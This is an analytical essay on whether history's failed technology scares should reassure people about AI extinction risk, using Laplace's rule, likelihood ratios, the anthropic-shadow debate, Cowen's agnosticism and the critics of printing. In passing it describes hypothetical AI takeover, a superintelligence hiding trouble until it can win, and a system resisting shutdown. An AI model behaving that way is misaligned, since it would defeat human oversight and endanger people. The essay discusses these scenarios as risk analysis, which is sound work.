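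After 1945 the fears became more specific. The essayist describes popular alarm over atomic explosions, then over fallout that would make the whole planet radioactive, then over nuclear winter, along with fears of overpopulation, the exhaustion of raw materials, pollution and global warming. With the interwar fear of new weapons, that makes eight popular forecasts of technological apocalypse before AI, all within about a century. At least five others never frightened the wider public: engineered pandemics, electromagnetic pulse weapons, grey goo, accidents at particle accelerators, and a feedback loop that turns moderate warming into runaway warming. Wakefield (2026), in *Frontier Panic*, adds AI to the series, arguing that it has replaced climate change as the main perceived threat to the planet.

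The eight forecasts overlap, so they provide fewer than eight separate tests of whether such forecasts come true. Three describe different ways for a nuclear war to end the world, and two come from the same 1972 book, *The Limits to Growth*. Some also share a campaigner, since Paul Ehrlich, the zoologist whose 1968 book *The Population Bomb* made overpopulation famous, later helped lead the campaign over nuclear winter.

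The gramophone, television and most other items on the columnists' lists do not belong with these eight. As the blog post *the doomers were right* describes, people thought television would ruin reading, coffee houses would upset the social order and machines would put textile workers out of work, and Socrates thought books would weaken memory. All of these are forecasts of social change. If columnists count only forecasts of mass death, the "many" in the first premise falls to about eight, or about thirteen with the obscure ones.

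### How many of them were wrong

According to *the doomers were right*, the social forecasts largely came true. Machines put textile workers out of work, coffee houses harboured revolutionaries, and few people today can recite an epic poem from memory. Some of these claims go beyond the evidence, and the blogger offers none that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. The blogger also accepts that the old alarmists exaggerated, for example by warning that coffee shops would destroy society rather than that they would breed rebels. The blogger thinks the benefits were worth the losses, but adds that the people who gave the warnings would probably disagree.

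A columnist who counts these warnings as failures is therefore partly expressing a preference for the world that resulted. That preference may be sound, but it doesn't show that the predicted change never happened, which the second premise requires.

Forecasts of mass death are easier to count as failures, because civilisation is still here, but Baldwin's is hard to score. The war he feared began seven years later, and bombers destroyed large parts of London, Dresden and Tokyo. The essayist in Palladium credits the people who predicted the bombing of cities with foreseeing the form it would take, but points out that the Second World War killed around seven per cent of Europe's population, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War. Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki passed their pre-war populations after about a decade. Baldwin was wrong about the end of civilisation but right about a catastrophe,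 so scoring his forecast as simply right or wrong would leave out part of what happened.

The essayist counts pollution among the failed apocalypses and says that the normal operation of industry could solve it. But the same passage describes wealthy countries making air scrubbers and lined landfills compulsory during the 1970s. Strictly, a false alarm is a warning of harm that would not have happened even without precautions. If the warnings helped bring in those laws, the clean rivers prove neither that the warnings were wrong nor that civilisation was ever in danger.

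Some of the forecasts were never tested. According to the essayist, people give an apocalypse twenty or thirty years to arrive and then lose interest, less because anyone has refuted it than because they are tired of waiting. Careful forecasters also hedge, which makes their forecasts harder to test. The *AI 2027* team, whose widely read scenario describes the arrival of superhuman AI, later stressed that 2027 had been only their single most likely year and that their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2032. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer whose work most AI doom campaigners build on, deliberately gives no dates. Sceptics can fairly object that forecasters deserve no credit for never having been wrong if they never commit themselves to anything that could turn out false.

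The second premise is therefore strongest for vivid predictions of total collapse by a specific date, such as worldwide famine in the 1970s, and much weaker for the cautious technical arguments that campaigners based those predictions on.

### Coffee and halibut

Yann LeCun, the computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has compared fears of AI doom to old fears about coffee. In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander examined a version of this argument circulating on Twitter, which was that people once worried about coffee and it turned out to be safe, so AI will be safe too. Alexander had seen the same argument many times, usually with overpopulation or global cooling in place of coffee, and was baffled that clever people found it convincing.

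Alexander offers a parody in which somebody once wrongly thought that halibut were not a kind of fish, so AI is also a kind of fish. Like the argument about coffee, it goes from one person's mistake about one subject to a conclusion about another. Since nobody would accept the halibut argument, he asks why the coffee argument looks any better, and he tries several readings of it.

People make the same argument with overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies, so it does not seem to rest only on the premise that most technologies turn out well. The premise may instead be that prophets of doom have a terrible record, since the world has never ended. But forecasts of overpopulation and cooling were about many deaths, not the end of everyone, and Alexander replies that mass death has happened often enough, in the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. This reply is weaker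 than he makes it look, because few people predicted the Black Death or AIDS years ahead. Those cases are evidence that disasters occur, but very little evidence that the people who warn of disasters know what they are talking about.

On a more modest reading, the coffee example shows only that alarm can be mistaken. That would refute someone certain of an AI catastrophe, but hardly anyone claims certainty. Those who consider a catastrophe possible but not certain already accept that the alarm could be mistaken, so they learn nothing new from the example.

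People who cite the coffee scare probably mean it as a reminder of other scares, such as those over marijuana and violent video games, and of the general lesson that worries often come to nothing. Alexander answers that a reader could as easily remember tobacco and leaded petrol, which people did not worry about enough. For the argument to work, someone would have to show that needless panics are more common than neglected dangers. He thinks nobody has done this and that it may be impossible.

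His last attempt concerns how examples work as evidence. Suppose a writer argues that Russia will win its war with Ukraine because it has good tanks. Perhaps a hundred aspects of a war matter as much as tanks, and two evenly matched armies will each be ahead on some of them. A writer looking for a Russian advantage would have found one whichever side was stronger, so the example should barely change the reader's estimate of who will win. If the writer had picked an aspect at random and Russia happened to be ahead on it, that would be slight evidence that Russia will win.

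The likelihood ratio expresses the same idea as a number, the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Anyone who looks for one silly scare will find one, whether AI is harmless or deadly. The coffee story therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and evidence with a ratio of 1 should not change anyone's opinion.

Sceptics have a better reply than the coffee thread suggests. They can say that the coffee example was meant to remind readers of a long series of alarms they already know about, not to prove the point by itself. If that series is real and somebody has sampled it fairly, it is evidence, and the halibut parody does not answer it, because a mistake about fish is not an example from any such record. Collins and Collins make this kind of argument in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Safety Arguments*. They compare doomsday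 predictions that proved accurate with others that did not and look for what separates them. They stress, among other things, that legitimate concerns come with solutions that people can act on.

Looking for traits that distinguish sound warnings from false alarms is the right approach, although anyone who picks the traits after learning how each story ended can make them fit. The AI warnings do reasonably well on specificity, since the open letter of March 2023 asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

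A fair sample would need a rule fixed in advance, which the Pessimists Archive does not have. For example, a historian could list every prediction of mass death in one newspaper's editorials over a century before checking any outcomes, and then record which came true. The historian would also have to count the disasters the newspaper failed to predict.

### Rutherford and Szilard

Alexander then asks whether he has ever fallen for an argument of the same form, and finds that he has. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, likes to tell people who are sure that superintelligence is impossible about the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen. Alexander had always thought the story a good lesson in humility.

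The story's argument, though, is that experts once wrongly called something impossible, so they may be wrong to call superintelligence impossible. An opponent could answer that experts also called perpetual motion machines impossible, and were right. Alexander admits he cannot say why Russell's story should count for more than the one about coffee. He ends by asking readers to tell him when he argues this way.

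The blog post *Don't Worry* explains why Rutherford was wrong. Physicists had solid evidence that chain reactions died out under the conditions they knew. Engineers then changed those conditions by using moderators, which slow neutrons down so that they split more atoms, and by making plutonium, which is scarcely found in nature. The blogger concludes that evidence from known conditions supports predictions only if nobody can change those conditions or if the results extrapolate smoothly to new ones. Even if something is impossible, that is reassuring only if the danger depends on it.

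The post draws the parallel with people who feel safe because present AI systems are too unreliable to improve themselves. Its argument is substantial and doesn't depend on a famous man's past mistake. A sceptic can dispute it by showing that the unreliability is permanent.

The sceptics' examples of false alarms also include one involving Szilard. In 1950, according to Palladium, he popularised the idea of a cobalt bomb, designed to spread fallout that would stay lethal for years. Many people feared that such weapons would sterilise the Earth. Nobody built one, and weather spreads fallout too unevenly to cover the globe. Columnists on either side of the AI debate can therefore quote Szilard, but neither quotation would tell readers much about AI.

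### What a clean record is worth

Suppose the historian's survey existed and every past warning of catastrophe in it had proved wrong. We could then estimate the chance that the next warning would prove right with a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century, which applies even to events that have never happened. Under this rule, if something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it will happen in the next trial is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

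The rule assumes that before the first trial every possible rate, from never to always, is equally likely. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of *n* trials in a row without the event is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A long run without the event therefore puts most of the weight on low rates. The weighted average of all the rates is 1/(*n* + 2).

| Past cases, all harmless | Chance that the next is a disaster |
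|---|---|
| 8 (the popular forecasts before AI) | 10 per cent |
| 13 (with the five obscure ones) | 6.7 per cent |
| 20 | 4.5 per cent |
| 200 | 0.5 per cent |

The first row matches the 10 per cent that Hinton called not unreasonable only by coincidence, but it does show how little a short record can rule out. A columnist who cites twenty harmless scares has shown, at best, that the next has a one in 22 chance, or about 4.5 per cent, of being real. Most governments would want to act if they believed the chance of mass death was that high.

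To get the probability down to half a per cent, a columnist needs 200 cases, and nobody can find 200 separate forecasts of mass death. Reaching that number requires adding scares about bicycles and gramophones, which never tested whether forecasts of mass death come true. Even 200 cases are less reassuring over a long run, since the same rule gives only about even odds that the next 200 will all be harmless.

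Sceptics can rightly object to Laplace's starting point, which treats it as equally likely that half of all inventions destroy civilisation and that one in a million does. Hardly anyone begins by believing that. But the list of past scares barely changes the estimate even from a more sensible starting point. In Laplace's formula, starting with a risk of 1 per cent is equivalent to having already seen 98 harmless cases. Twenty more lower the estimate to 1 in 120, or 0.83 per cent, a drop of less than a fifth of a percentage point from an estimate that was already low.

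All of these figures also depend on the third premise, that the next case comes from the same pool as the earlier ones.

### What a warning is worth

Laplace's rule deals with how often disasters happen. Columnists usually put more weight on the unreliability of the people who predict disasters, and the likelihood ratio is a better tool for assessing that.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 new technologies, ten are dangerous, so the risk for any one of them is 1 per cent. If people raise the alarm over 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and 30 per cent of the safe ones, they give nine correct warnings and 297 false alarms. Of the 306 technologies that draw a warning, nine are dangerous, or 2.9 per cent. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 30, or 3, and a warning nearly triples the estimated risk.

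In this imaginary world, 97 per cent of warnings are wrong, and a columnist could fill a book with accurate accounts of the 297 false alarms. The second premise would be true, and the conclusion would follow in the sense that any given warning is probably wrong. But a new warning should still make a sensible reader more worried than before, and a 2.9 per cent chance that it is right is high if the danger is the death of everybody.

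If people instead raise the alarm over 90 per cent of the safe technologies too, 9 of their 900 warnings are correct. That is 1 per cent, the same probability of danger the reader started with, so a warning is worthless as evidence. A record of false alarms can't discredit warnings any further unless people warn about safe technologies more often than about dangerous ones. Somebody could argue that they do, because the worst dangers take everybody by surprise. But then a lack of warnings should frighten us, and no columnist seems to draw that conclusion.

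Nobody has measured these rates, and the 90 and 30 per cent figures are only illustrative. Sceptics do have reasons to think the false-alarm rate is high. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* responds to an argument by Ryan Briggs, who pointed out that people have always predicted the end of the world at the hands of superhuman beings. In a reply under the post, he called the match between messianic prophecy and the AI warnings at the least "an exceptional coincidence".

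Briggs also relays an alternative explanation that he thinks is underrated. If the danger from AI is real but very strange, people who struggle to describe it will fall back on stories they already know, and the best-known story about a superior being who ends the world is religious. A true warning would then also sound like a prophecy. The resemblance is a reason for readers to trust their first impression less, but they can't tell from it which way the impression is wrong.

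False alarms weaken a new warning as evidence, but they do not count against independent reasons for concern. If the warning is worthless, a reader who put the risk at 1 per cent should stay there until other evidence changes the estimate. Suppose a safety test produces a result that is five times as likely from a dangerous system as from a safe one. The estimate should then rise to about 4.8 per cent, even if past scares about coffee were unfounded. If a specialist finds a flaw in the argument that a capable AI would seek control of resources, the estimate should fall, even if every earlier warning was right.

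Some reasons that seem independent of the warnings are warnings in another form. Surveys that ask researchers when superhuman AI will arrive collect opinions, and the essayist in Palladium is scathing about how graphs make them look rigorous. If a whole profession is prone to alarm, surveying more of its members will not help much, so the record of false alarms does count against the surveys. The essayist wants readers to hold out for a complete argument, including the step from "possible in principle" to "happening soon", which in the essayist's view every earlier forecast skipped. That is a fair demand, but making it means agreeing to judge the case on its details instead of on the record of earlier forecasts.

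### Observer selection

Nobody can look back on the extinction of their own species, and some writers think this effect, called observer selection, makes any record of survival misleading. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that it leads scientists to underestimate the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars.

Their simplest example is a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given period and that humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving. Out of 100 planets like the Earth, 50 would have no eruption, and people would live on. The other 50 would have an eruption, and people would survive on only five. Survivors studying the rocks would find evidence of an eruption on five of 55 planets, or 9 per cent. The true chance was 5.5 times as high. If a disaster always kills everyone, no planet with survivors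 would show evidence of one, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history can give no confidence about such events.

*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* uses this point against the argument from false alarms. People can only ever notice that doomsday preachers were wrong, because nobody would be around if the preachers had been right. The blogger writes that, for all we know, the preachers "may be great at their job".

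In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the Oxford philosopher Thomas (2024) rejects the reasoning. He agrees that survivors will tend to see fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but he also treats their long survival as evidence of a low rate. He argues that the two effects cancel out, so the observed frequency is a reliable guide to the true rate.

Suppose Jack knows that people on Earth have survived eleven periods with one eruption. He is deciding whether Earth is violent, with an even chance of an eruption in each period, or calm, with a 1 in 11 chance. People have a 10 per cent chance of surviving any given eruption. They are about 280 times as likely to survive eleven periods on a calm Earth as on a violent one. If they do survive, a record of exactly one eruption is about four times as likely on a violent Earth. Together, these comparisons favour a calm Earth by about 70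 to 1. Someone who looks only at the second comparison will think Earth is violent. Thomas calls this mistake base-rate neglect, because it ignores how rarely anyone survives on a violent Earth.

Thomas adds an observer called Jill, who lives on Mars. She would have survived to notice if an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, so observer selection cannot distort her view. She counts the eruptions and estimates a rate close to the observed one. Jack knows everything Jill knows about the Earth. The only difference is that he is Jack and she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why that should change anyone's estimate. The argument also covers disasters that would certainly kill everyone. People who see a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row should conclude that heads is very unlikely, and people who see a long history without extinction should reason the same way about extinction.

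A commenter on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* had raised much the same objection, using coins and painted tiles. *Against Anthropic Shadow* had concluded that the naive estimate was probably sound, while expressing concern that so many clever people thought otherwise. Thomas concedes that his result depends on a contested choice about when people should align their beliefs with known chances, and some philosophers of probability will not accept it. Even *A Pin and a Balloon*, which accepts the effect, estimates it at one or two orders of magnitude in most plausible cases and concludes that the Earth probably still has millions of habitable years ahead.

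The dispute affects one technology scare, the fear that a particle accelerator could destroy the planet. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that accelerators were safe because cosmic rays had been striking the Earth and Moon with far greater energy for about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues reply that the Earth's survival proves nothing, since nobody could have observed its destruction. On Thomas's reasoning, its survival is good evidence that accelerators are safe. The critics themselves point to an estimate that avoids the problem, in which Max Tegmark and Bostrom used the ages of planets and the Earth's late formation to calculate that such a disaster happens less than once in a billion years in our whole galaxy.

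The dispute matters less for AI than it seems. Ćirković and colleagues write mainly about natural hazards, and they say that deep history can generally tell us little about dangers humans create. The effect also doesn't hide disasters that leave survivors. If people on the 100 planets survived an eruption nine times out of ten, 95 planets would have observers, and 45 of those would show an eruption. That is 47 per cent, against a true chance of 50. A disaster that kills a tenth of humanity causes practically no distortion, because the other nine-tenths would remember it.

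Writers worried about AI cannot use observer selection to explain the shortage of smaller disasters, which would have left survivors to record them. If new technologies often threatened everyone, some accidents should have killed hundreds of millions of people without killing everyone, just as there are many medium-sized craters for every giant one. No peacetime accident with a new technology has come near that scale. A commenter under *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* similarly points out that scientists know of few, if any, near-misses for extinction from asteroids, supervolcanoes and, arguably, nuclear weapons. Sceptics can fairly count this record as evidence for their view.

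How much a record without serious trouble shows depends on whether the next kind of disaster would also range from small to large. Some risk-concerned writers expect that a superintelligence would cause no serious trouble until it could win against humans, in which case the lack of earlier trouble would show little. That is a claim about how AI systems would behave, and these writers have to support it with evidence about AI.

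## The printing press and the argument that nobody can foresee the effects

Sceptics can argue from history that nobody, optimist or pessimist, foresaw what earlier inventions would do, so nobody should trust a forecast about AI. This argument doesn't require the old warnings to have been false. The economist and opinion columnist Tyler Cowen made it in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, posted on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in March 2023. The essay reached a wider audience when The Free Press republished it in the week that Hinton quit Google.

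### Cowen's argument

Cowen begins by arguing that most living Americans have known only American dominance, which kept them fairly safe, and have never lived through truly radical technological change. He writes that AI is about to bring such change, and that American dominance may not last either. In his view, people who have lived in this bubble "outside of history" are badly placed to imagine what comes next.

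When printing began, Cowen writes, no one "had any real idea of the changes it would bring", and he thinks the same was true of fossil fuels and fire. In his view, people can predict the short-term effects of a radical technology, though imperfectly, but nobody, including Yudkowsky and Sam Altman, is good at predicting the medium or long term. So when somebody forecasts a high risk of extinction from AI, he thinks it is a mistake to argue on their terms. He recommends "radical agnosticism", in which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely" and extinction is one distant possibility among many.

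He also explains why people who discuss the risk tend to become more worried. Destruction is easier than creation, and easier to describe. Anyone can picture an explosion, but it is hard to picture how a society full of AI would function, so a person who reasons about the future from scratch will drift towards pessimism.

A reader might object that nobody would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land. Cowen replies that forgoing AI would not preserve the quiet period, which is ending anyway, so the question is whether we "at least get something for our trouble". He expects immense benefits from AI, including help with other existential risks and a longer spell of American dominance. He also thinks waiting might let China build it first, and he sees no prospect of international cooperation. He concludes that "we should take the plunge", although he supports alignment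 work and has funded some.

The lists of past scares rely on feared harms that never came. Cowen's case relies on effects that nobody foresaw, and several of his examples are harms. He credits the press with enabling the scientific and industrial revolutions, but he also says it led to the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao and, together with other innovations, played a part in the Wars of Religion. He would still take it "in a heartbeat". The Free Press's editor blurred the two arguments in an introduction, wondering whether Hinton would be remembered with the people who said the typewriter would ruin romance. The editor doesn't identify those people, and Cowen never mentions typewriters.

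Most readers will agree with Cowen that the printing press was worth the wars that followed it. They are judging it nearly six centuries later, as descendants of people who survived those wars. A technology can be worth terrible side effects if somebody survives to enjoy the benefits, but the people warning of extinction from AI doubt that anybody would.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander, the blogger who examined the coffee argument, calls Cowen's reasoning the "safe uncertainty fallacy" in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. He thinks people had long made the same mistake about timing, assuming that powerful AI must be far away because nobody knew when it would arrive.

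Alexander says he can't tell what the strongest version of Cowen's argument is, so he considers three versions. The first is that things very rarely kill all of humanity, so without strong evidence people should assume that AI won't. In reply, he asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what it was going to do, but few people would find that reassuring.

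It is also unclear which past cases to count. A sceptic could say that a hundred major inventions have failed to kill humanity, which gives a base rate near zero. Alexander could reply that a more intelligent human species has wiped out and replaced an older one about a dozen times, which gives a rate near 100 per cent. Bloggers call this exchange "reference class tennis", and Alexander thinks Cowen would need to argue for one set of cases over the other.

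The second version is that so many futures are possible that any one of them, including extinction, must be unlikely. Alexander responds by returning to the starship example, where the aliens might be missionaries, or scientists, or they might want to buy uranium and leave. He could invent enough harmless stories to bring his estimate of the chance of a massacre below half a per cent, but he would have learned nothing about the aliens.

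The third is that a danger nobody has proved counts as zero. Alexander recalls experts who said early in the pandemic that there was no evidence the new coronavirus spread between people, when nobody had studied whether it did. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten called this "null hypothesis football", in which each side treats its own view as the default and asks the other for proof.

Alexander's starship story is probably frightening because anyone who can build a ship that size and cross interstellar space is far more powerful than humans are. The story is therefore more about facing something much more capable than about uncertainty, so it isn't quite the case of pure ignorance that he needs. A sceptic who doubts that AI will ever be that capable can reject the comparison.

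Cowen's argument also has a better reading than the three that Alexander tries. Cowen complains of "a nine-part argument based upon eight new conceptual categories", and long arguments do deserve suspicion. If extinction required nine events, each with an 80 per cent chance given the ones before, all nine would happen only about 13 per cent of the time, even though each step looked likely. This is a good reason to distrust detailed stories about the future, but not a reason for calm, since a 13 per cent chance of extinction would be alarming.

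### Can anyone foresee the outcome without the details?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, answered Cowen's essay almost paragraph by paragraph. He agrees with much of it, including that printing and nearly every other major invention have been good, and he would accept the direct risks of GPT-4. But he denies that his fear rests on a long chain of steps. If people create something more intelligent than themselves that runs faster and can copy itself, he expects it to take control of the future one way or another, and most of the results to be bad for humans. On this view, a large share of the possible scenarios end in extinction.

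Cowen's agnosticism should lower the estimated probability of disaster if disaster requires a particular sequence of events. But if most sequences lead to disaster, not knowing which one will occur makes little difference, just as a chess beginner can expect to lose to a grandmaster without foreseeing a single move.

Mowshowitz thinks that when humans mastered fire, an observer could have predicted that they would multiply, dominate the Earth and destroy much that other animals depended on. He points to the myth of Prometheus, in which the gods forbid humans fire because they fear humans will use it to displace them. This is weak evidence, because the people who told that story had lived with fire for a very long time, and prediction is easy after the event. His readers also found counterexamples to the claim that cleverer creatures displace less clever ones. Dolphins have not exterminated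 shrimp, and monkeys did not wipe out lions. Another reader replied that intelligence may make extermination possible only above some threshold, which humans have passed and AI might pass.

A reader of the same post raised a simpler objection, that Cowen uses the difficulty of predicting a technology's long-term effects to dismiss technical arguments about its immediate ones. An engineer can predict that a reactor design might melt down without knowing how nuclear power will change the world over a century. This is consistent with Cowen's essay, which accepts that people can predict the short term. The objection works against anyone who treats all forecasts about AI as equally hopeless. But an engineer who warns of a meltdown has a design to inspect and well-tested physics to apply, and nobody has either for a superintelligence. The warning about AI falls somewhere between the engineer's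 forecast and a forecast about the next century, and people who make it have to show that it is closer to the engineer's.

Cowen's claim that standing still is impossible doesn't depend on unpredictability. If China will build dangerous AI whatever America does, an American halt may not make anybody safer. Mowshowitz concedes that this could be true, and offers figures that he says he doesn't endorse: perhaps a 50 per cent chance of dying if America builds the technology quickly and 75 per cent if China does. Building it might then be the less bad choice, he argues, but people should choose knowing the odds instead of treating an undefined risk as nearly zero. In the plane analogy, he says he would get to work on air safety.

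Cowen's race argument also depends on forecasts about what China will do, and on the predictions that governments will fail to cooperate and that AI will prolong American power. He also says that the good effects of AI will considerably outweigh the bad. He accepts short-term predictions, and he could defend some of these as short-term. But if he can foresee this much, he can't refuse to discuss other people's forecasts on the ground that nobody can foresee anything.

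### Twenty scenarios

A reader who takes Cowen at his word and tries to be agnostic might write down twenty ways the next few decades could go and, having no idea which is most likely, give each a 5 per cent chance. In one, AI makes medicine cheap. In another, it disappoints investors and little changes. Three end in disaster, through an engineered virus, a failed attempt to shut down a system that has seized control, and a war that AI weapons escalate.

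Every specific scenario on her list is unlikely, as Cowen says, but the three disasters together have a 15 per cent chance, higher than the 10 per cent figure that caused such alarm in September 2026. Cowen asks people not to be impressed that extinction is on a par with other distant possibilities. But people can worry about the total risk without knowing which disaster will happen, just as the owner of a wooden house can buy fire insurance without knowing which appliance might start one.

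But the 15 per cent comes from the way she wrote the list. Another agnostic with the same ideas about the future could divide them differently.

| How the agnostic divides the futures | Scenarios | Disasters | Risk if all are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original list | 20 | 3 | 15 per cent |
| Each harmless future becomes three versions | 54 | 3 | 5.6 per cent |
| Each disaster becomes four versions | 29 | 12 | 41 per cent |

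A sceptic can therefore make the risk look small by imagining many kinds of prosperity, and a worried writer can make it look large by imagining many kinds of virus, without either learning anything about AI. Someone who splits the virus scenario into four should also split its 5 per cent probability, giving each part 1.25 per cent, so that the total stays at 5 per cent.

Alexander raises this problem against Cowen, but it is also a problem for his own advice. He says that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent. Someone totally uncertain about whether AI will kill everyone, leave people alive but without control, or leave them in control would have to give each outcome 50 per cent, which adds up to 150 per cent. Cowen gives no number, and Alexander's own estimate of 33 per cent doesn't come from this rule. Alexander says he reached it by thinking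 about the question for a long time.

So ignorance alone can't produce a figure, high or low. The weights have to come from views about how AI systems will behave and how people will respond, and Cowen advises readers to avoid those discussions. *Wizards and prophets of AI* calls the crux of the dispute "epistemic", meaning that the two sides disagree about how anyone could know. It also argues that the more confident optimists are that human ingenuity can overcome any obstacle, the more they should worry about something non-human that acquires the same ability.

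### What the early critics of printing feared

Cowen's claim that nobody foresaw the effects of printing is a historical claim. Records show what some early critics objected to, and it was seldom what later writers suggest.

Johannes Trithemius, the abbot of Sponheim in Germany, wrote *De laude scriptorum* (In Praise of Scribes) in 1492. According to Wondermark's *True Stuff*, he feared that monks who no longer copied books by hand would become lazy and neglect their devotions. He also preferred vellum to paper because it lasted longer. But he published the treatise as a printed book in 1494 and used printed books to enlarge the abbey's library, according to History of Information's *Trithemius Favors Vellum over Paper for Long Term Information Storage*. Elsewhere he called printing a "marvelous and hitherto unheard of art" (translation quoted in Purple Motes' *Trithemius on printing, scribes,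 and reason*, 2012).

Johannes Trithemius did not think that there were too many books. According to the reader's notes at Skull and Book (2014), he called that complaint an impious criticism of the church fathers, who wrote so many. The historian Noel Brann concluded that he was "one of printing's most vigorous Renaissance advocates" and gives the full case in *A Monastic Dilemma Posed by the Invention of Printing* (1979). He is therefore a poor example for columnists who want a monk who feared the press.

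In 1545 Conrad Gessner, a physician and naturalist in Zurich, published a catalogue of all the books he knew of. In its preface he deplored a "confusing and harmful abundance of books" and called on kings, princes and scholars to do something about it (Blair 2003, *Reading Strategies for Coping With Information Overload ca. 1550-1700*). McMahon adds that he distrusted the many badly written books, and that his own enormous catalogue made the abundance worse. But he did not object to the press itself, and thought that printing and libraries were crucial for passing learning on to the distant future (Blair 2017, *Humanism and Printing in the Work of Conrad Gessner*).

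Gessner is known in the history of technology panics largely because of a Slate article that the psychologist Vaughan Bell published in February 2010. The text at InfoStory's *A history of media technology scares, from the printing press to Facebook* (2016) describes the overabundance as "confusing and harmful" to the mind and suggests that Gessner may have been the first to raise the alarm about information overload. Bell added the words "to the mind", which make a scholar's complaint about sorting books sound like a medical warning and so easier to compare with fears about the internet. Bell quoted Gessner correctly on the radio programme On the Media that same week, but the article was already spreading. Technology Liberation Front's *Excellent Slate article on techno panics fears of info overload* (2010) recommended it to readers interested in "techno-panics". The worry also predates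 printing. Blair quotes Vincent of Beauvais on the multitude of books and the shortness of time in 1255, two centuries before Gutenberg's press.

Other popular examples are also poorly sourced. Hicks (2025), in *Benedictine monks versus Gutenberg*, quotes a petition that compares the printing presses to a brothel and complains that a young girl can now read Ovid "to learn sinfulness". His source is a popular history from 2013, not the petition itself. He also mentions a fifteenth-century Swedish bishop who denounced Gutenberg, and the basis he gives is having "read once" about the bishop.

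The story that Ottoman sultans banned printing is more widespread. *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), posted on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution a month after his essay on AI, quotes the historian Kathryn Schwartz. She argues that the surviving sources don't support the ban and that European scholars came up with it while trying to explain why Ottomans did not print. She found only two relevant decrees. One protected European merchants who sold Arabic books, and the other gave a man permission to print in Istanbul.

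Some real critics were harsher than Trithemius or Gessner. Erasmus accused printers of filling the world with books that were "foolish, ignorant, malignant, libelous, mad, impious and subversive" (quoted from Blair in Shelf Awareness' *Life in 1500*, 2010). In 1685 the French scholar Adrien Baillet came closest to predicting a catastrophe. He feared that the growing number of books would return Europe to the barbarism that followed the fall of Rome unless someone separated the useful ones from the rest.

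Baillet's warning is the best candidate for a false alarm about printing. Even so, it was conditional, and scholars did much of what he asked. Blair shows that the feeling of having too many books led them to produce bibliographies, book reviews and larger reference works. Europe probably would not have collapsed without these, but scholars were responding to a problem they had correctly identified.

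### What printing did

None of these critics mentioned some of the worst effects of the printing press. In 1487 a Dominican inquisitor, Heinrich Kramer, published *Malleus maleficarum*, a manual that argued that witches were conspiring against Christian society and explained how to interrogate and convict them. Between 1450 and 1750 European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them.

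In *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe* (2024), Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao tested whether printing helped the trials spread. They followed 553 cities from 1400 and recorded when each held its first trial, how many editions of the manual printers had issued in the previous ten years, and whether nearby cities were already trying witches. They also allowed for religious wars, bad weather and types of local government. When the number of recent editions rose from the average of 1.1 to 2.8, a city's odds of starting trials in a given year rose by about 30 per cent. Cities were also more likely to start trials if their neighbours had, or if they had strong trading links with other well-connected places.

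The result is less decisive than it sounds because, in any one year, the count of recent editions is the same for every city. The count can show that trials began more often in some decades than others, but anything else that changed over those decades could be part of the reason. A city's distance from the presses that printed the manual is a better test, and it showed no relationship with trials. The researchers reply that books travel, and they describe the association between editions and trials as modest. Their evidence from individual cases is stronger. Nuremberg's council consulted the book in 1489 when weighing charges against local people, and officials in Trier used it to justify and conduct trials in the 1580s.

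The researchers also don't claim that printing produced the new theory of witchcraft, which theologians had worked out earlier. Printing spread it to magistrates. Doten-Snitker told The Independent that new ideas from books and the influence of nearby trials "created the perfect conditions" for the persecutions. The finding was later exaggerated, as Gessner's complaint had been. The India Forum (2025) reported "a sharp rise in witch trials whenever new editions" of such texts appeared, though the researchers found a modest association and no immediate effect.

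The benefits were also slow and uneven. Literacy in Europe grew quickly in the sixteenth century, then stagnated or even fell across most of Western Europe, according to New America's *The 19th Century Moral Panic Over … Paper Technology* (2017). Enthusiasts misjudged the press as well. Discover's *How the Printing Press Ensures Eternal Enlightenment* cites the Marquis de Condorcet's 1794 history of human progress as an example of the eighteenth-century belief that print had secured enlightenment for good.

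Cowen is therefore largely right about the long run. But contemporaries did foresee, or quickly noticed, the most direct effects of printing, such as that monks would copy less, hurried printers would publish bad texts, and readers would have more books than they could manage. This roughly matches the line he draws between the short term and everything after it. The witch trials are harder to fit into his conclusion, because they began to spread within a few decades of the first printed books and were a deadly danger that no critic of printing had foreseen.

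## Electricity and nuclear power

People who feared electricity in the 1880s were worried about a real threat. Badly insulated wires were killing linemen and passers-by, and the danger receded only after cities, insurers and engineers changed how they installed electricity. Nuclear power, by contrast, has killed far fewer people than coal, and some sceptics think that fear of it did more harm than any reactor.

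### The wires of New York

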